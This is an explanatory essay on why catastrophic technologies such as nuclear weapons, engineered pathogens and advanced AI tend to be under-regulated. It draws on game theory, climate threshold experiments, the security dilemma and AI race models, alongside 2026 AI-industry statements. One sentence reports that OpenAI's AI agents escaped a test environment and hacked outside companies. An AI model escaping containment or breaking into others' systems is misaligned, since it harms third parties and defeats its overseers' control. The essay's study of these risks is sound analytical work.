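# Why societies may fail to regulate catastrophic technologies: collective action and political incentives

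## What the argument claims

Catastrophic technologies are those whose misuse, accident or uncontrolled spread could kill or harm people on a global or near-global scale. Nuclear weapons are the oldest clear example. Engineered pathogens are another, and many researchers now add advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Governments do restrain such technologies, sometimes well, but many writers in economics, law and political theory have argued that societies will tend to restrain them too weakly or too late, more because of decision-makers' incentives than because of ignorance. A company that holds back may lose customers to a rival that does not, and a government that spends money to prevent a disaster gets little credit when the disaster does not happen.

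In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies gave an unusually explicit example by signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short public statement. They wrote that the companies might be close to automating AI research, that AI systems could then advance beyond what humans can understand and control, and that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told reporters that month that pacing the technology was "in everyone's interest", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

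In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for companies to improve AI models more slowly. Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day, as Martin noted in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. But no common slowdown followed. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) listed the obstacles as competition at home and abroad, the profit motive, and pushback from President Trump.

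Some companies did hold back. OpenAI paused its model training after its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked into outside companies, Axios reported. On 30 November Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called this substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Weeks earlier, though, the nonprofit evaluator METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. A delay by one company also falls far short of the frontier-wide tools that the signatories had asked for.

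### The premises

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. A technology carries a serious risk that many people share, including people with no say in its development.
2. Restraint costs those who practise it, while the safety it brings goes to everyone.
3. Fear, greed, aggression and short-term reward drive the people who decide.
4. No institution changes these incentives in time.

Therefore regulation will probably be too weak or too late.

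The argument claims only that societies will probably fail to regulate catastrophic technologies. Its premises describe a tendency, so a few successes would not refute it. *Why the world must agree to regulate AI*, a Financial Times column that ran under that title in The Irish Times in June 2026, reached much the same conclusion: AI is dangerous, governments should certainly try to regulate it, and the attempt will in all probability fail.

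The Future of Humanity Institute's *Unprecedented Technological Risks* compared the risks of newer technologies with those of nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons need uranium-235 or plutonium-239, rare materials that governments can guard. Synthetic biology and AI may have no such bottleneck, so small countries or even terrorist groups could get hold of them once they exist. The paper also expected very large benefits from these technologies, which is part of the difficulty, because the benefits give societies a reason to develop them despite the danger.

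The claim about who bears the burden of restraint rests on the idea of a public good, a benefit that nobody can be excluded from and that one person's use does not reduce. Protection from a global catastrophe fits this definition closely. If one country's caution prevents a pandemic, a careless neighbor is protected too, and nobody can charge it for that protection. The neighbor can free ride, benefiting while others bear the burden. De Neufville (2021), in *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, points out that private and common interests are easier to align when suppliers can restrict a good to those who have paid for it. Suppliers cannot restrict protection from a global catastrophe in this way.

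The premise about motives groups together fear, greed, aggression and short-term reward, which work differently. Fearful actors defect (refuse restraint) to avoid being the only ones restrained, while greedy actors defect to gain from the restraint of others. An aggressive actor counts a rival's loss as its own gain, which in a formal model means a negative weight on the rival's payoff. Short-term reward motivates politicians who face an election before the danger arrives. It overlaps with what the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener calls the tragedy of the uncommons, the neglect of catastrophes too rare for societies to learn from. All of these motives push towards weak regulation, but they need different remedies, and treating them as the same causes a good deal of confusion in the debate.

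The argument depends mostly on its claim about institutions. Within a country, a government can encourage restraint by fining polluters or licensing laboratories. No comparable authority exists between countries, and its absence can also affect domestic politics. The historian Niall Ferguson, as reported by The Irish Times, describes two simultaneous AI races, one among a few companies and one between the United States and China, and argues that the second largely explains why Washington has not regulated the first. In *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, Trager (2022) judged that governments had been ineffectual in recent decades at regulating dangerous new technologies, such as autonomous weapons and synthetic biology. That judgement supports the argument's conclusion, but it does not by itself show that incentives caused the failure.

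### Fear and greed as payoffs

Game theory gives fear and greed an exact meaning. Take two players, say two companies or two states, each of which must either cooperate by restraining itself or defect by pressing ahead. Four payoffs describe the situation from one player's side:

- T (for "temptation") is what a player gets by defecting while the other cooperates.
- R ("reward") is what each gets when both cooperate.
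- P ("punishment") is what each gets when both defect.
- S ("sucker") is what a player gets by cooperating while the other defects.

Simpson and Van Vugt's *Sex Differences in Cooperation* defines greed as T − R, the extra gain from exploiting a partner who cooperates, and fear as P − S, the extra loss from cooperating with a partner who does not. *The Effects of Greed and Fear in Symmetric and Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemmas* (Kim, Ullrich and Krueger, 2018) traces the terms to the psychologist Clyde Coombs, writing in 1973. Which of these motives is present depends on the order of the payoffs.

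| Game | T | R | P | S | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whether the other cooperates (a payoff of 4 instead of 3) or defects (2 instead of 1). Both therefore defect and get 2, although both would get 3 by cooperating. Promises do not help, because each player would want to break them.

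The stag hunt, which Simpson and Van Vugt call the assurance game, differs only in that T and R have changed places. A player who expects cooperation now does best by cooperating (4 against 3), so greed has gone. Fear remains, since cooperating alone still brings the worst result. Everything turns on what each expects of the other. If p is the probability that the other player cooperates, cooperating yields 4p + 1(1 − p) on average and defecting yields 3p + 2(1 − p), so cooperation pays once p exceeds one half. In general the threshold is

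(P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)].

If being the only one to show restraint becomes much worse, so that S falls from 1 to −2, fear rises from 1 to 4 and the threshold rises from one half to four fifths. Two players who both want mutual restraint, and who each think the other is 70% likely to show restraint, will then both press ahead.

Laboratory experiments suggest that fear or greed alone can keep many people from cooperating. Simpson and Van Vugt review games between strangers who played once, without knowing their partner's sex. In one game, participants could be exploited but could gain nothing by exploiting their partner, so they had a reason for fear but not for greed. Only 43% of men and 26% of women cooperated. In two studies of a game with greed but no fear, 22% to 33% of men and 47% to 57% of women cooperated. These percentages do not apply to companies and states, which deal with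 each other repeatedly and have reputations to protect, but removing greed need not produce restraint among them either.

Axios and Martin both called the competition between AI companies in 2026 a prisoner's dilemma, but the executives' own statements sound more like a stag hunt, in which each would slow down if they could be sure that the others would. The small steps they took also fit a stag hunt. When Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the access of an employee, Altman called it a great idea and said OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News. But money may give each company a reason to continue even if the others slow down. Both companies were preparing in September to sell shares at valuations above a trillion dollars, and Martin observed that the market's reaction worked against a slowdown, with AI stocks falling in the week of the joint calls for one. However,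 Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its delay, though one day's price can move for many reasons. The distinction matters in practice because a reliable way of checking on rivals may be enough in a stag hunt, while a prisoner's dilemma also needs penalties for defecting or rewards for holding back.

### Where the argument comes from

Parts of the argument are very old. Thucydides, the Athenian historian of the fifth century BC, has Athenian envoys explain that fear, honour and interest drove their city to build and keep its empire. Interest is close to greed, and honour overlaps with the wish to dominate. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people without a common power over them fall into a war of all against all, and that only a sovereign can end it.

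The modern version begins with the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which challenged the assumption that people with a shared interest will act on it. In a large group, each member's contribution makes little difference and members benefit whether or not they contribute, so rational members hold back unless something compels or rewards them. Small groups often manage better. In "The Tragedy of the Commons", published in *Science* in 1968, the ecologist Garrett Hardin described a herdsman who gets the whole gain from adding one more animal to a common pasture but bears only a fraction of the harm from the overgrazing it causes. *Social Dilemmas* (Dawes, 1980) gives a numerical example. Ten bulls on a pasture weigh 1,000 pounds each, and adding an eleventh would reduce the weight of every bull to 900 pounds. The herdsman who adds it owns 1,800 pounds of cattle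 instead of 1,000, but the total on the pasture falls from 10,000 pounds to 9,900.

Dawes also defined a social dilemma for any number of players. Each individual does better by defecting, whatever the rest do, yet everyone does better if all cooperate than if all defect. The definition covers payoffs such as money or security, and Dawes warned against predicting behaviour from these payoffs alone. People also care about others, follow norms and obey their consciences, so Hardin's conclusion that freedom in a commons ruins everyone does not follow. The same warning applies to the premise about motives, because showing that restraint leaves an actor worse off does not show that nobody will choose it.

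In *Catastrophe* (2004), the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner applied this kind of reasoning to extreme risks such as asteroids, bioterrorism and laboratory accidents. He argued that societies spend too little on these risks, partly because people reason badly about tiny probabilities and partly because officials with short terms have little reason to care.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the most general view in a 2019 paper on the "vulnerable world". He hypothesised that if technology keeps advancing, it will eventually reach a level that makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade, according to the summary *civilizational vulnerabilities*.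 In the default condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing what nearly everyone condemns, and the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. Human motives also vary widely, with many actors following their own interest and a few willing to cause destruction for its own sake.

Some of Bostrom's scenarios depend on those few, and in these the incentives of governments are only part of the problem. Others match the argument here more closely. In one, powerful states gain a weapon that gives an advantage to whoever strikes first. In another, very many people each have a reason to do slight damage, and the combined damage is devastating. Bostrom's solution would require far stronger policing and global governance, which carry their own dangers.

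### When weak regulation counts as failure

The phrase "too weak or too late" in the conclusion needs a standard. Regulatory failure means restraint that is weaker or later than the affected people would choose if they could decide together, using the information available at the time. Deciding together removes the fear of being the only one restrained. The standard excludes hindsight because a government that missed a danger nobody could have seen was unlucky, and its ministers' incentives may have had nothing to do with it.

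In the language of the games, the standard requires that R exceed P, meaning that everyone must be better off under common restraint than without it. Often they are not. Dawes contrasted Hardin's herdsmen with Adam Smith's butcher and baker, who feed the town by pursuing their own interest. Leaving Smith's tradesmen alone is the right policy, and leaving AI alone may be too, if its dangers are small enough. At a conference in September 2026, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia took the opposite side from Amodei and urged developers to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). They disagree about what the payoffs are, which a theory of incentives cannot settle.

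Inaction can also be justified for two further reasons. Dawes noted that rewarding or coercing people into cooperation sometimes takes more resources than society gains from it. Society may also lack knowledge. *Social Control of Technological Risks* says that managing a risk well requires both enough knowledge to identify the better response and enough legal, political and managerial capacity to carry it out. The argument from incentives is mainly about capacity, so a case in which the knowledge was missing is weak evidence for it. Inaction is harder to justify when careful policy can reduce a risk without much harm to the technology. *Managing existential risks from Emerging Technologies* says that governments certainly should adopt such policies.

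Without such a standard, the argument could not be refuted, because its defenders could count every unregulated technology as confirmation and dismiss every regulated one as regulated too little. The standard requires them to show what people would have chosen together, which nobody can observe directly. The closest available evidence is a decision-maker's admission that it wants common restraint but cannot sustain it alone, so the statements of 2026 are stronger evidence than the usual warnings from outside an industry. They are not decisive, because a company can ask for rules that it expects to hurt its competitors more, and Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of this.

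## Free riding on the prevention of catastrophe

Preventing a global catastrophe is a public good, so every country has some reason to leave the cost to others. But a country that did so would suffer in any resulting catastrophe too, and few governments would knowingly accept that to save money. Whether this shared danger removes the temptation to free ride depends largely on how precisely people know where the danger begins.

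Most of the research concerns climate change, which is not a technology in the sense used here. But the reasoning applies to any harm that sets in at a threshold. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, who ran the main experiments, also did not mention the climate to their participants.

### A threshold that everyone can see

In ordinary free riding, each contribution does a little good. Suppose a country pays c to reduce a danger slightly, and each of N countries gains b. If c is larger than b but smaller than bN, the contribution benefits the group but leaves the contributor worse off. This is a prisoner's dilemma with N players, and economists have usually described climate negotiations this way.

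*Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) added a threshold to the prisoner's dilemma. If countries together cut emissions by enough, they avoid a catastrophe; otherwise, each suffers a loss X. Suppose that X is much larger than the cost of prevention and that everyone knows where the threshold lies. If all the other countries are doing their share, a country knows that shirking would cause the catastrophe, so it does its share too. Universal contribution is therefore a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no party gains by changing only its own choice. Universal neglect is also an equilibrium, because no country can reach the threshold alone. The threshold thus turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game like the stag hunt, in which the remaining difficulty is trusting the other countries to contribute.

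An earlier experiment seemed to show that groups could fail to overcome even this difficulty. In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues put players in groups of six and gave each player €40. In each of ten rounds, players could contribute €0, €2 or €4. If a group collected €120, its members kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they lost their remaining money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version. According to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, most groups missed the target, and only about half reached it even when the probability of loss was 90%.

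Missing the target in the 10% version was not really a failure. A player who contributed nothing would keep €36 on average, while one who paid a fair share would keep €20, so a group deciding together would have taken the risk. At 90%, a player who contributed nothing would keep only €4 on average, so missing the target was a mistake. Barrett blames the rules, which did not let the players talk to each other or sign a treaty.

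Barrett also works out what a treaty would do in the same game. If all six players sign, each pays €20 and keeps €20. If one refuses, the other five cut their total contribution to €84, knowing that the outsider will then find it worthwhile to pay the missing €36. The five keep €23.20 each, while the outsider keeps €4, which is €16 less than it would have kept by signing. This result assumes that the five can commit before the outsider chooses, an assumption Barrett defends by pointing to the custom that treaties bind those who sign them.

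All this depends on countries knowing where the threshold is. If they don't, a contribution only makes catastrophe somewhat less likely, most of that benefit goes to other countries, and the prisoner's dilemma returns. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be does not have this effect in Barrett's model, because countries can base their decisions on the average loss.

### The experiment with poker chips

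Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested these predictions on 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany. The students played in groups of ten, once for real money after five practice rounds. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and contribute them to a joint project. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every member lost a much larger sum.

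Before contributing, each student proposed a group target and pledged a personal contribution. Everyone saw the proposals and pledges, none of which were binding.

The four versions of the game differed in whether the threshold and the loss were fixed or uncertain. The threshold was either 150 chips or a number between 100 and 200, which a computerised wheel picked after the students had contributed. The loss was either €15 or a random amount between €10 and €20 that averaged €15.

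When the threshold is known, restraint is in each student's financial interest if the others contribute their share. If nine students contribute 15 chips each, the tenth can complete the 150 chips needed by spending €6, of which €0.75 comes back. Refusing would save that student €5.25, but the group would miss the threshold and the student would lose €15.

When the threshold is unknown, each chip between 100 and 200 lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to every player. With the ordinary €0.05 added, the chip returns €0.20 to its buyer and €2.00 to the group. An expensive chip costs €1, so the group does best if all 200 chips are bought, but any player who buys an expensive one loses money on it. Without expensive chips, the total cannot pass 100, and up to that point even a cheap chip returns only half its price to its buyer. Self-interested players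 would therefore buy no chips, although each would end up €14 better off if all ten bought every chip they could.

| Threshold | Loss | Mean proposed total | Mean pledged total | Mean actual total | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

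Eighteen of the 20 groups that knew the threshold avoided catastrophe, compared with none of the 20 that did not know it. Luck played little part in those 20 failures, because 16 of the groups had made catastrophe certain and the other four had reduced its probability only to between 80% and 93%. The two groups that knew the threshold but crossed it each failed because one student gave far less than promised. Most groups had aimed almost exactly at 150, which left no margin for one unreliable member.

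The students who didn't know the threshold pledged more than the others but contributed about half as much. Of the students who knew the threshold, 98% contributed at least what they had pledged, compared with 18% and 25% in the two versions where it was unknown. In a questionnaire afterwards, most students who didn't know the threshold said they had used their pledge to encourage others to contribute. Their guesses at the threshold averaged close to 150, so they had not misunderstood the odds.

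The students gave different reasons for contributing so little. When only the threshold was uncertain, 30% mentioned distrust or resignation, 24% wanted to maximise their own payoff, and 33% said that the chips were cheap or that they had compromised between their own interest and the group's. Fear and greed seem to have mattered about equally.

The theory got one thing wrong, because contributions under uncertainty were well above zero. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *Negotiating to Avoid "Gradual" versus "Dangerous" Climate Change*, added a version without a catastrophe to see whether the danger itself had made a difference. Groups in that version contributed 49 chips on average, compared with 77 under an unknown threshold and 151 under a known one. The danger of a catastrophe at an unknown threshold therefore raised contributions, but not by nearly enough to avoid it.

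### How precise the knowledge must be

Scientists can sometimes narrow the range in which a threshold lies. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, worked out how narrow it must be. If the others are doing their share, buying the last expensive chips pays as long as

X / (width of the range) + b ≥ c,

where X is the loss, b is the small benefit that each chip brings to its buyer in any case, and c is the price. With a loss of €15, a benefit of €0.05 and a price of €1, the range can be at most 15.8 chips wide.

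Cooperation among the students broke down at about that width. When the threshold lay between 145 and 155, four groups in ten removed the danger entirely and the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding catastrophe. When the range was 140 to 160, no group avoided it.

The formula also implies that a large enough catastrophe can discourage free riding even when nobody knows exactly where it begins. If the loss had been €95 instead of €15, the original range of 100 to 200 would have been narrow enough for mutual restraint to hold. This gives some reason for hope, because the catastrophes at issue with engineered pathogens or AI are very large. The economist Martin Weitzman went further, arguing that, on certain assumptions, the expected gain from cutting emissions is infinite. Barrett observes that every country should then want to do all it can, whatever the others do.

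He does not adopt those assumptions, citing the economist Kenneth Arrow's objection that they imply people put an infinite value on their own lives, which everyday behaviour contradicts. In practice, the choice depends on how much decision-makers expect their own country to lose from a disaster, compared with what it would give up through restraint. A government that thinks a disaster is unlikely, or that it will mostly strike elsewhere, is in effect acting as if X were small.

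### Would countries let it happen?

Some people expect governments to free ride until the danger is obvious and then act together at the last moment. In *International Climate Agreements and the Scream of Greta*, Maggi and Staiger (2022) model when this would happen and when countries would let catastrophe occur in equilibrium.

Each country in the model gains from its emissions, while every unit of carbon in the atmosphere harms each country by the same amount, λ. A country acting alone emits until the gain from one more unit equals λ, ignoring the equal harm to every other country and the harm to later generations. Carbon accumulates, and a country collapses once the total passes a critical level.

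If that level is the same for all countries, the last-minute rescue does happen. The generation that reaches the brink cuts emissions just enough to stop the carbon from rising, and it needs no treaty to enforce this, because any country that emitted more would destroy itself. But the world stays at the brink from then on, with a damaged climate and much lower consumption than earlier generations had.

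The outcome changes if some countries are more vulnerable than others. The collapse of the most vulnerable country would harm the others only through the cost of its refugees. If that cost is less than their gain from continuing to emit, they keep emitting after the country reaches its limit, and it collapses. Small differences between countries' limits are enough to cause this. An international agreement may save some countries that would otherwise collapse, but it can still let others collapse, partly because future generations cannot take part in the bargaining.

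Three further complications weaken the hopeful case. If the damage would come long after the threshold is crossed, a generation may cross it unless it cares enough about its descendants. But caring about descendants also creates a problem, because a country that expects everyone to share the burden of a later rescue has less reason to hold back now. And if enough governments doubt that the threshold exists, those that believe in it may be unable to prevent the catastrophe alone.

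Catastrophic technologies can fall on either side of this distinction. A war that ended civilisation would threaten nearly all countries alike, but a pandemic might not, because a government that trusted its own vaccines and borders to protect its citizens would be in the position of the less vulnerable countries.

### From students to states

The laboratory results match some of what governments have done. In the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, countries named a limit of 2°C of warming and then made voluntary pledges that, as Barrett and Dannenberg noted, were almost certain to miss it. But this match is weak evidence that threshold uncertainty led to the inadequate pledges. Domestic politics could have produced the same pledges, and Maggi and Staiger acknowledge leaving out influences such as the political power of the fossil fuel industry.

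Governments also act for other people, so a minister who weakens a treaty may gain votes or avoid a fight with an industry, whereas a student who held back a chip kept the money. Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016) tested part of this in the laboratory in *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*. Elected players decided for their groups and risked losing the next election. Voters favoured representatives who bargained hard and left others to make up the shortfall. The groups still cooperated, although elections did not remove the conflict between them.

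A large state has more reason than a small one to prevent a global harm, because it would suffer a larger share of the damage. Each student in the poker-chip game received only a tenth of the benefit from a chip. A player who held the stakes of six of the ten students would have received €1.20 from an expensive chip, enough to make it worth buying. The same would have been true for two players with three tenths each, if they had decided together. This is encouraging for technologies that only a few powerful states can develop, because an agreement between two or three governments might cover most of the danger. The prospects are worse if the technology becomes cheap, because more parties then need to hold back and each has a smaller stake in doing so.

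States also deal with each other for decades, whereas the students in the poker-chip game met only once. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, ran a ten-round game with 240 people at the University of Western Australia. Players in groups of six started with $40 each, made pledges in the first and sixth rounds, and could see after every round who was keeping them. The threshold for a group's total contributions was either $120 or an unknown amount between $0 and $240, and players in groups that missed it lost 90% of their remaining money.

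Groups that knew the threshold had a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and groups that did not had a 42% chance. This drop is milder than the earlier collapse, and free riding explains very little of it. Complete safety would have taken all the players' money. According to the researchers' calculations, a group deciding together would have paid $106.67 for a 44% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Self-interest alone would have led the group to pay about $11. The groups paid $101.40 on average, nearly as much as if they had decided together, so they hardly failed by the standard of regulatory failure used here.

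Free riding was easier to see when the players received a warning halfway through. Hurlstone and colleagues told some groups that the threshold lay between $84 and $156, and others between $108 and $132. The groups would then have done best to pay for complete safety, $156 with the wider range and $132 with the narrower one, but they paid $109 and $124 on average. The probability of avoiding catastrophe was 38% with the wider range and 61% with the narrower one, though with only ten groups in each version, the improvement over 42% could be due to chance.

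Repeated dealings clearly help, as long as each side can see what the others do. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that players also did better when they could tell each other how they felt and what they expected, although committed free riders took no notice. Barrett is less optimistic about treaties, even between countries that meet repeatedly. The natural punishment for a country that cheats is for the others to stop cooperating too, but this would also hurt them, so they would be tempted to forgive the cheat and start again. A potential cheat can foresee this. Barrett and Dannenberg therefore recommend penalties that countries would be willing to carry out, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals.

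### Which dangers have a known threshold?

Barrett lists several other problems that have thresholds. Above a certain amount of debris in low orbit, collisions create more debris, which causes more collisions, until satellites can no longer operate there. Above a certain level of antibiotic use, resistant bacteria outcompete those the drug can kill. Below a certain population, a species of fish dies out. In each case, people know that a threshold exists but not exactly where it is. Fish stocks are especially difficult because nobody can count them directly, and good catches can continue until shortly before a collapse.

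The danger from engineered pathogens and AI may be better described as a series of risky steps than as a total that builds up towards a limit. One laboratory accident could start a pandemic, however careful every other laboratory had been. Suppose that a step brings a country a gain of g and raises the probability of a catastrophe by p, and that the catastrophe would cause each of N countries a loss of X. The country has a reason to take the step if g is greater than pX, but the world as a whole loses if g is less than pNX. Taking a step when g is between pX and pNX is a form of free riding, because the country keeps the gain and leaves most of the risk to others. Nobody would want to take a step known to bring disaster, but many countries may keep taking steps that each carry a small and unknown risk.

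The students in the experiments also knew that every threshold in the range was equally likely, but nobody knows the odds this clearly for a new technology. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* describes mixed evidence on whether this matters. In some studies groups did worse when they did not know the odds, and in others it made no significant difference.

*Pacing the Frontier* suggested that the automation of AI research might be a threshold for AI. But automation happens by degrees, and the statement did not identify a measurable level at which control would be lost. The head of Nvidia evidently did not think the danger called for slowing down. This disagreement resembles Maggi and Staiger's case in which governments disagree about whether a threshold exists, and restraint by those who believe in it may not be enough.

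Better measurement could change the incentives if it were precise enough. In the climate games, a warning had little effect unless it placed the threshold within roughly 10% of its true value, and Hurlstone and colleagues caution that such percentages are hard to translate to the real climate. They would be harder still to translate to AI, where researchers do not agree on what to measure. A precise measurement may also come when there is little time left to stop, because the surest way to locate a threshold is to get close to it.

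## Fear of rivals and the logic of racing

Two governments can end up in a dangerous race even if each is willing to make its full share of the sacrifices that safety requires, because neither can be sure that the other will hold back.

### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, by the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), gives the best-known account of how this happens. States face a security dilemma when the steps that make one of them safer make others less safe. Bars on a house's windows protect it without threatening the neighbours, but a navy that can protect its own country's shipping can also raid other coasts and cut off other countries' trade. When Germany started to build a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British correctly saw it as a weapon aimed at them, but they often overlooked how exposed German trade and colonies already were to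 British ships.

Fear can also narrow the options that officials consider. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. He never mentioned that neither country might build one.

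In Jervis's view, the strongest driver of the dilemma is the harm a state would suffer if it cooperated while the other side defected. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does, but a vulnerable one may have to act on the first ambiguous sign of cheating. Americans disagreed about how severe this harm would be when they debated whether to rush to develop the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country would be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly bring catastrophe.

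The severity of the dilemma also depends on two features of the available weapons. The first is whether they favour attack or defence. If whoever strikes first is likely to win, even a peaceful state has a reason to strike, and a small increase in one side's forces frightens the other. The second is whether observers can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Fortresses cannot be used to invade, so a state that spends its money on them shows that it does not intend to attack. Together these two variables give four situations.

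| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Attack and defence look alike | Most dangerous: a state can hardly protect itself without threatening others | The dilemma remains, but states can be safe without matching every rival weapon |
| Attack and defence look different | Peaceful states can recognise each other, but aggressors have an opportunity | Safest |

Engineered pathogens and AI seem close to the most dangerous situation. A laboratory studying a virus to make vaccines looks much like one studying it to make a weapon, and an AI system that finds software flaws can help repair or exploit them. Nuclear weapons are more complicated. Nobody can reliably defend a city against them, but a state whose own weapons would survive a surprise attack can retaliate, so it has less reason to panic at a rival's preparations.

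### A race in which safety costs speed

Jervis was mainly concerned with war. In a race to be first with a new technology, haste can also cause an accident that harms everyone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race between teams trying to build the first powerful AI.

1. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and µ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
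3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. Winning with a working AI is worth 1, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams.

At an enmity of 0, a team does not mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity may reflect fear of what the rival would do with its victory, or it may be a form of aggression. The parameter µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is 2, the most skilled team's skill advantage can be up to twice what any team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

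Suppose first that the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. They all choose the same level of safety, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the cut brings a gain of εse/µ. But it also makes disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which costs ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

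s = µ / (en),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity therefore both reduce safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when µ is 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
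|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities is dangerous here because it lets teams see when cutting precautions would help them win. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak and is careful if it is strong. The strongest team wins, so the danger is greatest when all the teams happen to be weak. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team. If that lead is Δ and the enmity between teams is e, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to the maximum of 1. If it were any more cautious, the second team would have reason to cut its own precautions and overtake it. Two strong teams that discover they are almost level will therefore drop nearly all their precautions. However, public knowledge can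 be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and skill matters little.

Both fear and greed push teams to cut safety in this race. If two teams with an enmity of 1 know they are equally capable and both choose complete safety, each has an even chance of winning, worth 0.5. If one cuts its safety to 0.9, it wins for certain and gets 0.9 on average, while the other gets 0. If both cut to 0.9, each gets 0.45. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Greed is the 0.4 a team gains by cutting safety when its rival does not, and fear is the 0.45 it loses by staying safe when its rival cuts.

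Suppose that the only alternative to complete safety is a drastic cut to 0.4. A team that makes this cut alone gets 0.4, which is less than the 0.5 it would get if both teams were cautious, so greed no longer gives it a reason to cut. Fear still does, because a team whose rival makes the cut gets 0.2 by following and 0 by staying careful. The choice is therefore a stag hunt, and teams that trusted each other would not make the cut. But they could still reduce safety to 0.4 through a series of small cuts, each of which is tempting in itself.

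### When knowing about a rival helps

The fastest team always wins in this model, although real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a race between two states. A state whose score is ahead by d wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−md)),

where m measures how decisive a lead is. When m is 0 the race is a coin toss, and as m grows the leader becomes certain to win.

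In the model's main example, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m, the decisiveness of the race, is above about 6. At that level, a state whose lead equals half of what it could gain by dropping all precautions wins 95% of the time. In less decisive races, public knowledge makes disaster less likely, because states compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart, and states with similar capabilities gain too little from reducing precautions. The race is still at least as safe when states know no one's capabilities, including their own, as when each knows only its own, but governments can hardly choose such ignorance.

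Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which even the eventual loser conducts dangerous tests. Each state then provides only part of the total safety and relies on the other for the rest, and this free riding makes the race even more dangerous.

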